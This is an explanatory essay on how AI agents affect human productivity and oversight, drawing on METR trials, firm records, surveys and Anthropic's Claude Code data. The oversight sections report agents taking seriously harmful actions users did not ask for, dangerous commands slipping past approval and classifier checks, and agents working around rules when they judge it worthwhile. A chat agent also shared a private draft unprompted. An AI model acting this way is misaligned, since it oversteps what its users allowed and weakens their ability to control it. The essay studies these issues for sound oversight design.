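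METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately in a survey of technical workers. The 349 respondents reported a median change of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, though METR gives reasons to doubt the size of this figure. A change of tasks can't explain the gap in the early-2025 trial, because developers had listed their tasks before they knew which ones would allow AI.

### The follow-up and its missing tasks

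METR began a second trial in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. By then, many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and advised against relying on them.

Tasks took the returning developers an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

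The change from 19% longer with AI to 18% shorter is stronger evidence of improvement than either interval alone suggests. By a rough calculation from the published intervals, which treats the trials as independent, a shift this large would occur only about one time in 40 if AI's effect had stayed the same. But six of the original 16 developers didn't return, and those who did may have been the ones who worked best with AI. The models, the tools and the developers' experience had also all changed, so their effects can't be separated using these figures.

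METR's more serious concern was that the trial was missing the developers and tasks most likely to benefit from AI. More developers now refused to take part because they would have to do half of their work without AI. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. Among the developers who did take part, between 30% and 50% said that they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

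If developers hold back some tasks from a trial, its results can miss most of the benefit of AI. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take two hours each by hand, and AI saves 5% of the time on each. A ninth task, much like those that one developer admitted avoiding, takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI cuts the total time for all nine tasks from 36 hours to about 17, a saving of 52%. If the developer submitted only the first eight, the measured saving would be 5%.

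This reasoning assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up, but the first trial gives some reason to doubt that they can. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) tested the assumption on the tasks that developers did submit. AI saved an estimated 6% of the time overall and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial saving. Their predictions therefore seem somewhat informative, and METR is probably right that its estimates understate the benefit. However, AI may have saved much less time on the withheld tasks than the developers believed it would.

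Random assignment also failed to keep the two conditions comparable after developers submitted the tasks. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, so the times may not be for work of equal quality.

Agents also made time measurements unreliable. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many developers were running agents on several tasks at once. Suppose a task takes 50 minutes by hand. With an agent, the developer spends ten minutes writing instructions, the agent works for 40, and the developer spends ten more checking the result. The task takes an hour, 20% longer than by hand, but the developer works on it for only 20 minutes, 60% less than by hand, and may finish something else while the agent runs. After each switch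 between tasks, the developer also needs a little time to remember where they were, which they might log under either task or not at all.

A trial that can't separate idle waiting from time spent on another task can't measure communication overhead, and its estimate of total time is also doubtful.

Even a reliable 18% saving would not rule out process loss. If a task took developers 100 minutes alone and 82 minutes with AI, but the best possible use of AI would have cut it to 60, they would have lost 22 minutes to poor teamwork despite finishing sooner.

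### One task and eight hours of human work

METR tried a different design in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud published on 30 November 2026. Every participant had the same task of making a fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further, usually for a particular purpose.) METR randomly assigned each participant to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active human time. People with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour performance after about 4.4 hours, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

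The design avoids several of the follow-up's problems. Participants can't hold back tasks because there is only one task, and nobody has to give up AI. Active human time also fits the way people use agents, because it leaves out the hours when only the agent is running.

| | Early 2025 | From August 2025 | November 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | AI allowed or forbidden | AI allowed or forbidden | Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 |
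| Main tools | Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | Newer tools, increasingly agents | The assigned model |
| Tasks | 246, chosen by developers | Over 800, chosen by developers | One, the same for everybody |
| Time counted | Developer's time per task | Developer's time per task | Active human time |
| Result | 19% longer with AI | 18% less (returning), 4% less (new) | 4.4 hours instead of 8 |

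The first two trials compare people with and without AI, while the pilot in the last row compares people using Opus 4.6 with people using Fable 5, so the rows don't show a trend. If people with Opus 4.6 were twice as fast as people without AI, those with Fable 5 were about 3.6 times as fast as people without AI. If Opus 4.6 instead slowed people down by a fifth, those with Fable 5 were about 1.5 times as fast as people without AI.

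A ratio of times can also make a small difference in results look large. When people optimise a program, they often find the easy gains first. Suppose the Opus 4.6 group cut the script's running time from 60 minutes to 21 in the first 4.4 hours, then needed the remaining 3.6 hours to reach 20. If the Fable 5 group got to 20 minutes in 4.4 hours, it would be 1.8 times as fast, but its script at that point would run only one minute faster than the other group's. Whether the time saved matters depends on how useful that last minute is.

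Counting only human time leaves out elapsed time and the expense of computing. Somebody who starts an agent in the evening and reads its results in the morning spends little active time, but has to wait until the next day and may run up a large computing bill. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's formula, performance depends on tokens and human minutes. The pilot fixes the limit on minutes and varies the model. An employer short of skilled researchers would care most about human minutes, while one with a deadline would also want to know the elapsed time.

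The task is also unusually easy to check. A program can time each new version of the script, although someone still has to confirm that the model trains as well as before. The open-source developers had to satisfy demanding reviewers and fit their changes into a million lines of code. An AI assistant that halves the human time spent on the script might save much less time on the developers' work, where unwritten knowledge caused some of the delay.

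The ratio of 1.8 doesn't measure how much of the work the people contributed, because it could be the same whether or not Fable 5 needed their help. Only a run of the same script with the agent alone can show how much they contributed.

METR had earlier studied agents that optimised code on their own. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR also sketched a hypothetical curve for people working with AI, which would beat both people alone and AI alone if people chose well when and how to use the AI. The developers in early 2025 didn't meet that condition, since they kept using tools that slowed them down. The pilot replaces the hypothetical curve with measurements from real teams, but it is much easier for a team to be faster than one with an older model than to beat the newer model alone.

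The pilot's speedup also does not show which part of the teamwork improved. Fable 5 may have found better optimisations, needed fewer corrections, or run for longer before it needed an answer from a person. Better optimisations would raise the team's potential, while the other two changes would reduce its overhead. Researchers could separate these explanations by labelling screen recordings, as Becker and colleagues did, and comparing the time each group spent on instructions, checks and repairs.

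Saving hours on one task may not increase what a person gets done in a month, because a developer who finishes sooner may still have to wait for somebody else to review the code. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) used a 19-day suspension of Fable 5 and five model upgrades in Claude Code to look for an increase in everyday programming output, and found none.

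## Workplace records, interviews and surveys

Timed trials stop when the developer finishes the task, so they can't measure pass-through, the share of a productivity gain at one stage of work that shows up in finished output. Workplace records are the best source of evidence on it.

### Software records from 718 firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from Jellyfish, a company whose software helps managers track their engineers' work. The August 2026 version of the paper covers about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The records include code from GitHub, tasks from the project-tracking program Jira, calendar entries, personnel data and usage data for three AI tools.

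The firms adopted AI at different times. Chen and Stratton compared changes at firms that had adopted it with changes over the same months at firms that had not. If code output rose 40% at the adopters and 10% at the others, the estimated effect would be about 30 percentage points. They made separate estimates for coding assistants, which suggest code or answer questions, and for agents.

| Measure | Effect of assistants | Effect of agents |
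|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests (code submitted for review) | +5% | +23% |
| Finished Jira issues (tasks) | Small rise, not significant | Small rise, not significant |
| Finished Jira epics (whole projects or features) | Small rise, not significant | Small rise, not significant |

All three coding gains from agents are statistically significant, but the only significant gain from assistants is the rise in commits. For agents, the estimates rule out a rise in finished output of more than 12%. Pass-through could be zero, and if the true rise were 12%, it would be 40% measured from lines of code and about half measured from pull requests.

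Chen and Stratton checked whether firms had finished the same number of issues but made each one bigger. They trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no change in the average predicted time.

Firms might also have used agents to do the same work with fewer people. Total employment did not fall by more than 2.9% after firms adopted agents, but the estimate for engineers is much less precise and rules out only a fall of more than 13.8%. A firm that did the same work with 13.8% fewer engineers would get 16% more output from each one, so engineers could have become moderately more productive without the gain appearing in the output figures.

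### How review becomes the bottleneck

After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article about the paper, reports that the number of changes requested per pull request nearly doubled while the size of pull requests stayed flat, which suggests that the drafts got worse. The article also describes a junior engineer from Chen and Stratton's interviews whose project had only one person authorized to approve changes. That person could review the engineer's work about once a week.

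In Chen and Stratton's model, AI affects both the amount and the quality of the code engineers submit, and either effect can overload reviewers. Suppose a team submits 100 changes a week and its reviewers have 45 hours to review them. Each review takes 20 minutes and one change in five needs a second review, so the average change takes 24 minutes and the reviewers need 40 hours. If agents then raise the number of submissions by 23% and the average review time stays the same, the reviewers need about 49 hours.

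| Situation | Submitted | Need a second review | Review time per change | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 100 | 20% | 24 minutes | 100 |
| Agents, same quality | 123 | 20% | 24 minutes | 112 |
| Agents, lower quality | 123 | 35% | 27 minutes | 100 |

If quality stays the same, the reviewers have time to review 112 changes a week, and pass-through is about half. If the share needing a second review rises to 35%, they finish only 100, and pass-through is zero. In that second case, the engineers are still 23% more productive by their own count, but unreviewed changes accumulate at 23 a week.

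The loss in this example depends on who may review. Suppose the team also spends 400 hours a week writing code and any engineer can review any change. Moving nine of those hours from writing to reviewing would let the team finish 120 changes, even at the lower quality. A review bottleneck therefore lasts only if reviewers are scarce, as on the junior engineer's project, or if managers don't move people to reviewing.

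Review delays can become long even when reviewers still have spare time. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, a reviewer who is busy 80% of the time has an average of four changes waiting or under review, and one who is busy 95% of the time has 19. *Queue & AI* (2026) argues that AI makes these delays worse because it speeds up the typical draft but produces a few that take very long to correct. One such draft holds up everything behind it. Reviewers also miss some errors, which come back later as extra work.

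### Weak points in the comparison

The estimates assume that, without adoption, output at early adopters would have followed the same path as at late adopters and non-adopters. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing of adoption depends largely on security checks, legal approval and small trials, which take longer at some firms than at others for reasons unrelated to growth. That is plausible, but a firm might also hurry its purchase because it expects a busy year. Pipeline Mag raises the possibility that some firms tightened their approval rules after outages, which would have slowed reviews even if the code was as good as before.

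The date of adoption is also imprecise. In an earlier analysis of Jellyfish data, Chen and Stratton counted a firm as an adopter from the day it began using a business licence for GitHub Copilot or Cursor. The measured effect would be too small if some engineers had already been using AI through private accounts or ignored the new licence. But this would shrink the measured gains in both code and finished output, so it does not explain why one is so much bigger than the other.

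Activity counts give the same weight to an issue that fixes a spelling mistake and one that prevents a data leak. They also wouldn't rise if engineers used the time they saved to go home earlier or learn something. Epics can take months, so some of the benefit of agents may not have arrived by March 2026. The logs can't show whether a longer review wasted time or caught a serious fault.

The paper's findings also changed between versions. Jellyfish, describing a preliminary version that covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, wrote that code quality did not seem to be suffering. The August version attributes the review bottleneck specifically to agents, so the spread of agents may explain the change. Chen and Stratton revised the paper again in November, with 445 million events from 655 firms and data up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good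 News*, sees the new version as further evidence that developers now produce code faster than they can read it.

### Other records of code and releases

Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub for a working paper of May 2026. They found that AI coding tools increased the amount of code much more than the number of software releases, according to Hyrax's *Code Writes Itself. Review Doesn't. The MIT/Wharton Numbers* (2026). Autocomplete tools raised lines of code by 228% and releases by 10%. Agents that developers direct as they work raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

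Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, attributes the gap to human bottlenecks late in the process. This seems to be only part of the answer, because most of the shrinkage occurs between lines of code and pull requests, before a colleague has reviewed anything. Developers may be throwing away much of what the agents write, or submitting far longer pull requests. The bottleneck explanation better fits the drop from 65% more pull requests to 20% more releases, an increase about 31% as large.

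The coding gains are much larger than Chen and Stratton's, partly because a firm's average includes engineers who rarely use the tools. But comparing users with non-users can exaggerate the tools' effect. Osmani, in *Agentic Code Review*, cites figures from the analytics company GitClear in which daily AI users produced about four times as much as non-users, but only about 12% more than they had produced a year earlier. Stronger developers were more likely to be daily users, and GitClear accepts that this inflates even the 12%.

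More code can also require more coordination. A study by Song and colleagues, cited in *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), found more contributions and more coordination in open-source projects that used an AI assistant.

### Forty-five times the code at Anthropic

The widest gap between code output and results is at Anthropic. In an October 2026 securities filing, the company reported that daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. METR estimates a speedup of only 1.9 times in Anthropic's progress on benchmarks since October 2025. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for that estimate, which drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly estimated in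 August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research.

Unlike benchmark scores, which track the results of research, lines of code are an input to it. Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* gave a figure of 8 times for the second quarter and said it almost certainly overstated the true productivity gain. Engineers are very unlikely to have become more than five times as productive in the following three months. More likely, the extra code was worth less per line, or the company counted it differently.

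Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, offers a way to get from one kind of figure to the other. He assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI and that the rest of their work has not sped up. In a standard economic formula, research output per person then grows with the square root of the amount of code:

research output per person = (growth in code)^0.5

With 8 times the code, a researcher gets about 2.8 times as much done. But research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa uses an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt in which the overall pace, with computing power held fixed, is

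research pace = (research output per person)^0.55

so 2.8 times the output per person gives only 1.8 times the pace. The table applies both formulas to the quarterly figures, with the filing's 45 for the last quarter.

| Quarter | Code per person | Research output per person | Research pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| Early 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
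| Spring 2026 | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| Summer 2026 | 45 times | 6.7 times | 2.8 times |

The average pace over the four quarters is 1.9 times, the same as METR's estimate, and the calculation includes no new coordination loss. The match is partly luck, because both exponents are rough guesses, the two baselines differ, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions. Even so, the fact that code is only one part of research can account for most of the gap between 45 and 1.9.

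Coordination losses may still have reduced the gains from AI, because AI did not cause all of the acceleration. METR guesses that it caused about 80%, which would mean that AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had good reason to expand its computing power as AI made its researchers faster, and that accounting for this expansion brings AI's share below half, or less than 1.45 times. METR's figure is about 9% below the 1.9 in the calculation, and Tadepalli's is over 20% below it.

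Coordination can explain only part of that shortfall. Kwa's very rough central estimate is that AI uses 1.8 times as many lines of code for the same function, which by itself would lower the predicted pace by about 15%. Researchers also use AI to write code that they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa says people at METR have built a tool to draw the links between a project's tasks, and have redone a project's whole statistical method for one quick check.

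New coordination losses therefore probably explain little of the gap. Ordinary coordination may explain more, since meetings, briefings and reviews belong to the half of the work that Kwa assumes has not sped up. O'Reilly's *Coding Was Never a Bottleneck* cites a June 2026 talk by Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Anthropic's Claude Code, who said that verification, code review and security had replaced writing code as her team's bottlenecks. Outsiders can't check how much this matters for research, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

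### An agent in the team chat

Logs record that a review took longer, but seldom why people working with an agent lose time. Interviews can provide some of the reasons. Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, studied an agent that took part in the group chats, documents and bug lists of over 20 teams at a large technology company. It could act without being asked, for example by scheduling a meeting or filing a bug. Over five months it gave more than 11,000 responses, or about five per team per working day if all the teams used it throughout. In June and July 2026, the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams.

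Many of the problems came from unwritten rules. The agent treated every file in a shared folder as current, so it quoted old notes as settled policy. On one team, it left many comments on documents about contradictions that were only differences between earlier and later versions. Developers lost working time the next morning dealing with the notifications. On another team, it tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs. It also turned informal brainstorming into documents that nobody opened.

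Other mistakes involved what to share and when to speak. After one person told colleagues that a poster was coming along well, the agent posted a link to the unfinished file. It had access to the file but had no information that the owner wanted to keep it private for now. The agent also proposed meetings to settle lively debates that the participants were enjoying, and someone then had to turn down a meeting that neither they nor their colleague wanted.

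We would expect missing context to cause coordination losses like these. A new employee makes similar mistakes but usually learns from a few disapproving looks. Here the team had to notice the unspoken rule, put it into words and hope that the agent would remember it. When one participant asked the agent to respond less often, it agreed in a friendly way, but the participant did not know whether or where it had stored the request.

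Participants found it hard to trust the agent because its abilities were so uneven. It found a bug in a way that one participant thought no human would have tried, yet it misjudged social situations that a junior colleague would have handled. People usually assume that someone who does one task well can manage a similar one, but this wasn't true of the agent. One participant had to watch everything it did, and another learned early on to ignore it. Some teams did better by giving it only low-stakes tasks at first, as they would a new employee.

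It became less clear who directed the agent and who was handling a request. One participant compared the agent to an intern taking orders from nine people. Another described a bystander effect. When he asked for help in the chat, the agent reacted to the message, and colleagues assumed that somebody was dealing with it when nobody was. This resembles social loafing, but the cause is a misleading signal rather than a wish to save effort. A rule that the agent may react to a request only if it has taken on the task would probably solve much of the problem.

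The agent also changed what people were willing to write. It sent some of them private messages about their tone, and once objected to a sarcastic joke. Some participants moved sensitive conversations, such as those about hiring, to chats without the agent. That protected their privacy but spread the team's knowledge across more places. One participant suspected that his team was using its chat less, though the researchers did not measure this.

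The agent also helped. When a technical lead asked it for a design document, it found one that a colleague had sent a month earlier and that had got lost in the chat, and the lead approved the document. In a channel with 1,500 members, the agent persuaded two people who were dominating the conversation to move to a side thread.

The study can't show whether the agent's help outweighed the disruption. Qadri and colleagues deliberately chose people with both good and bad opinions of the agent, so the number of complaints doesn't show how common they were among users. Four of the 17 participants had used it for only a week. The developers had also given the agent a lot of freedom to see what would happen. A more reserved agent would cause fewer of these problems and probably find fewer lost documents. Some co-authors had built the agent, but they took no part in the interviews or the analysis.

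### Supervision, workslop and fatigue

Surveys reach far more people than interviews, but they depend on people's estimates of how they spend their time. In a 2026 poll, 6,000 office workers answered questions about supervising AI. Hale (2026), in *Workers are spending hours every week 'botsitting'*, reported that workers deliver faster with AI but then spend hours each week checking on it and fixing the problems it causes.

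Supervising an agent takes time but may still save time overall. Someone who spends six hours a week supervising an agent saves four hours if the work would otherwise have taken ten, but loses two if it would have taken four. To tell these cases apart, a survey also has to ask how long the work would have taken without AI, which the developers in METR's first trial misjudged.

Some of the extra work falls on people who did not use the AI themselves. In research published in September 2025, BetterUp, a workplace coaching company, and the Stanford Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to be useful. About 40% said they had received some in the past month, and they spent an average of almost two hours dealing with each instance. The researchers estimated the cost at $186 a month for each affected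 worker, or about $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people.

That total counts the recipients' time but not any time the senders saved. If a sender saves half an hour and a colleague loses two hours, the company loses an hour and a half, but the sender would look more productive in a log of documents produced. The survey also relied on recipients to recognise AI-generated work, and it had no comparable figure for the hours they lose to bad work that colleagues write themselves. BetterUp has an interest in showing that companies need help with how their employees work together.

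Other sources give some support for the basic pattern. According to Scientific American, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, noted that engineers can end up helping co-workers with incomplete software that those co-workers made with AI. Some open-source projects have also received more low-quality AI submissions, which take up their core developers' time. In both cases, the person who generates the code saves effort by leaving work to someone more skilled.

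Overseeing AI may also be tiring in itself. Boston Consulting Group, which advises companies on adopting AI, surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers and published the results in March 2026. About 14% of those who used AI reported what the researchers call "brain fry", mental fatigue from using or overseeing more AI than a person can handle. Workers' ratings of their own productivity rose with the number of AI tools they used, up to three, and then fell.

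The survey can't show that the extra tools caused the fall, because people with the most demanding jobs may both use the most tools and be the most tired. The number of tools also isn't the number of agents, since one person may run six agents in a single program. But some limit is likely, because each extra agent needs some of the person's attention, and switching between unrelated tasks is itself tiring.

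The way a survey asks its questions can matter as much as its sample size. People who have just read a definition of workslop may recall more instances of it. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) judged that a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little useful evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also cited its earlier research, which had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. In March 2026, the median respondent in an Anthropic survey estimated a fourfold gain in their own output. Kwa's formula gives a 2.4-fold gain for that quarter, but it excludes any help with work other than coding.

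The surveys and Chen and Stratton's logs both suggest that checking has become a larger part of the job. The logs are better evidence of this because they don't rely on people remembering how long a review took. But they can't confirm the number of hours, since a pull request that waits three days may take only ten minutes to read. They also don't record tiredness, or the annoyance of repairing a colleague's careless draft. Researchers could better estimate time and tiredness by briefly asking people at random moments in the working day what they are doing and how tired they are, then matching the answers to the logs for the same hour.

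## Keeping people involved as agents improve

Employers have at least four reasons to involve people in agents' work: people may improve the output, prevent serious harm, take responsibility for the result, or keep up skills that somebody will need later. The first reason weakens as agents improve, because the reviewer condition gets harder to meet. The others could justify involving people even where doing so lowers average accuracy, but each needs its own argument.

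### When some errors do far more harm

The reviewer condition weights all errors equally. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 invoices and gets 99% of them right. A reviewer fixes half of its errors but spoils 2% of its correct answers. That means 50 errors fixed and 198 correct answers spoiled, so accuracy falls from 99% to about 97.5%.

Now suppose each of the agent's errors means paying a fraudulent invoice for $1,000, while each spoiled answer only delays a valid payment, at a cost of $10. Without review, the agent's 100 errors cost $100,000. With review, the 50 missed errors cost $50,000 and the 198 delays cost $1,980. Review therefore saves about $4.80 per invoice before the reviewer's pay. If the reviewer costs $60 an hour, the company saves money as long as each invoice takes less than 4.8 minutes to review.

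In general, if a missed error costs R times as much as a spoiled answer, then

saving per case = (1 − a)qR − af

where a, q and f have the same meaning as before and the saving is in units of one spoiled answer. Before counting the reviewer's time, this reviewer is worth having whenever R is above about 4.

This reason for review also weakens as agents improve. With the same reviewer and the same costs, the saving falls to 30 cents per invoice when the agent is right 99.9% of the time, and to nothing at about 99.96%. But people tend to give better agents higher-stakes work. If the 99.9% agent handles invoices ten times as large, review again saves $4.80 on each.

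The calculation assumes that the reviewer's own mistakes do little harm. That is reasonable where a reviewer can only block or delay an action, but not for a pharmacist who can change a correct dose to a lethal one. It also assumes that the reviewer catches half of the errors, which may be far too optimistic for people who approve an agent's actions all day.

### Approval fatigue

The most cautious way to prevent harm is to require human approval for everything an agent does. Claude Code originally worked like this, asking users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

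Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. For a better test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. An automated check that uses an AI classifier to sort safe actions from risky ones blocked the same commands in 937 cases, or 89%.

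People would have added very little to the automated check. Using both would have stopped 943 dangerous commands instead of 937, because the testers refused only six of the 116 that the check missed. That rate of about 5% is well below their overall rate of 13.6%, so the commands the check missed seem to have been harder for people too.

The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. In the invoice example, a reviewer who caught 5% of errors would save only 30 cents per invoice, which pays for 18 seconds of the reviewer's time.

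Anthropic sells Claude Code and has an interest in showing that it can run with fewer interruptions. The testers were also working on somebody else's code in a test environment, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose own files were at risk. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how often the automated check blocks harmless ones. Even so, the gap is so large that people would have to be several times as careful in their own work to match the check.

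Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker because users chose their mode and may have used the two for different jobs.

Too many permission requests can also lead people to turn them off altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests switched off. A company that requires approval for every step may therefore end up with less protection than one that requires it for a few.

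Anthropic made the automated check the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026, though it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, agrees that constantly asking people for approval doesn't work, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands got past the check. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. This protects people even when nobody notices a dangerous command, but it also prevents agents from doing work that requires such access, such as fixing a customer database.

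### How much freedom people give agents

People don't necessarily stop supervising agents when they stop approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

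Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the people who reach 750 sessions may always have differed from those who gave up after ten. Someone who approves every step also has less need to interrupt, because they can refuse the next request instead.

People mostly interrupted the agent to help get the job done. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some corrections may have prevented harm, but none of the five most common reasons was specifically to stop a dangerous action. The interruption rate is therefore better evidence that people are steering the agent than that they would stop it from causing serious harm.

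Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. In 35% of these stops, it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval. Such questions can draw on the person's knowledge with little effort, but they depend on the agent noticing that it is unsure.

Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but the longest grew quickly. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic concludes that people were giving models less freedom than the models could handle. This may be true of the models' ability, but people might still sensibly supervise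 a capable agent closely where a mistake would be serious.

Anthropic also looked at nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, where there are more steps to supervise. These figures are rough because Claude classified the actions and could not see any checks that customers made later.

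### Four ways to oversee an agent

If so few actions are irreversible, a company could save a lot of human time by requiring approval only for those. Suppose an agent completes 20 tasks a day with 50 actions each. At Anthropic's rate, eight of the 1,000 actions are irreversible. Assume that a person needs 15 seconds for a routine approval, two minutes for a careful decision about an irreversible action, ten minutes to review a finished task, and half an hour to audit a task and its log.

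| Arrangement | Human time per day | Can a person stop an irreversible action? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 4 hours 10 minutes | Yes | Attention falls |
| Approve irreversible actions | 16 minutes | Yes, if the system flags it | Unflagged actions go through |
| Review every result | 3 hours 20 minutes | No | Too late for some harms |
| Audit one task in ten | 1 hour | No | Misses most individual errors |

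Selective approval offers the most protection for the time it takes, but only if the system flags the right actions. If it also flagged 5% of the harmless actions, the person would get about 58 requests a day instead of eight. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused only 5% of dangerous commands after 50 requests. Some harm also comes from a series of steps that each look reversible. For example, an agent might copy a confidential file into a shared folder, which somebody could undo only until a colleague read it.

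Reviewing results makes the most sense where quality matters and the reviewer condition holds. A reviewer can stop a bad report from reaching a client, but can't take back an email the agent sent while writing the report. Review may also become a bottleneck, as it did at the software firms.

Auditing is better at finding patterns than at catching single errors. If one task in 100 contains a serious fault, the agent in the example produces a faulty task about every five working days. An auditor who checks a tenth of the tasks would find a fault about every 50 working days, after about ten faulty tasks had gone out. That may be acceptable for internal notes but not for medical letters. But an auditor has time to read carefully and can use what they find to change the agent's instructions or the list of actions that need approval.

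For much office work, the best arrangement probably combines limiting the agent's access to the systems it needs, checking every action automatically, requiring human approval for the few actions that could do lasting damage, and regularly auditing the rest. Requiring approval for selected actions also worked well in the simulated teams, although simulated approvers don't get tired. No randomised experiment with real people has yet compared these combinations, so the ranking is based partly on calculations.

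### Control, delegation and lost oversight

People who agree on these figures may still disagree about who should be in charge. Microsoft gives priority to human control in its 37-page draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published in September 2026. The company plans to use the draft to guide model development from 2027, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* reports that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

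The best argument for this ranking is that an agent that breaks rules when it thinks doing so is worthwhile has to be right about that. If failing a task costs $10 and a workaround that goes wrong costs $1,000, workarounds save money only if fewer than one in 100 goes wrong. The danger is more than theoretical, since AI laboratories disclosed a number of unintended actions by their own agents in October 2026.

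Critics can reply that failing a task is sometimes the more harmful choice, for example if an agent stops managing a hospital's power supply. People may also have the right to control an agent but not pay enough attention to exercise that right. Giving priority to control doesn't have to take much of people's time, however, because an agent can accept every instruction to stop and still work for hours without asking for approval.

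In *Human Tool*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose that the agent should run the work and call on a person, much as it would call on a search engine, when it needs an ability it lacks, information only the person has, or permission. They start from the finding that teams tend to do worse than the AI alone when the AI is the stronger member. They suspect this happens partly because people still have to plan and coordinate the work, which the AI could do better.

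Tang and colleagues tested the idea with 32 participants, half of whom planned trips while the other half outlined stories. Each participant did two 15-minute tasks, leading one and letting the agent lead the other. Travel plans scored 86.7% for accuracy when the agent led and 72.7% when the person led. Story outlines were also better when the agent led, and they took less mental effort. Travel planning took less effort too, but that difference could be due to chance.

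These results support letting agents coordinate short tasks, but they don't show that the person contributed anything, because no agent was tested alone. The agent in charge also had instructions to guide and encourage participants and a profile of each one's knowledge and preferences, so some of the gain may have come from better questions. Some participants felt "carried along" by its guidance.

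An agent that decides when to call a person won't call if it doesn't recognise the danger, which is a more serious weakness when the aim is to prevent harm. The research agent tested by Emami and colleagues hardly ever asked when it had the choice. A company could fix this by deciding in advance which actions always need permission and letting the agent choose when to ask about everything else.

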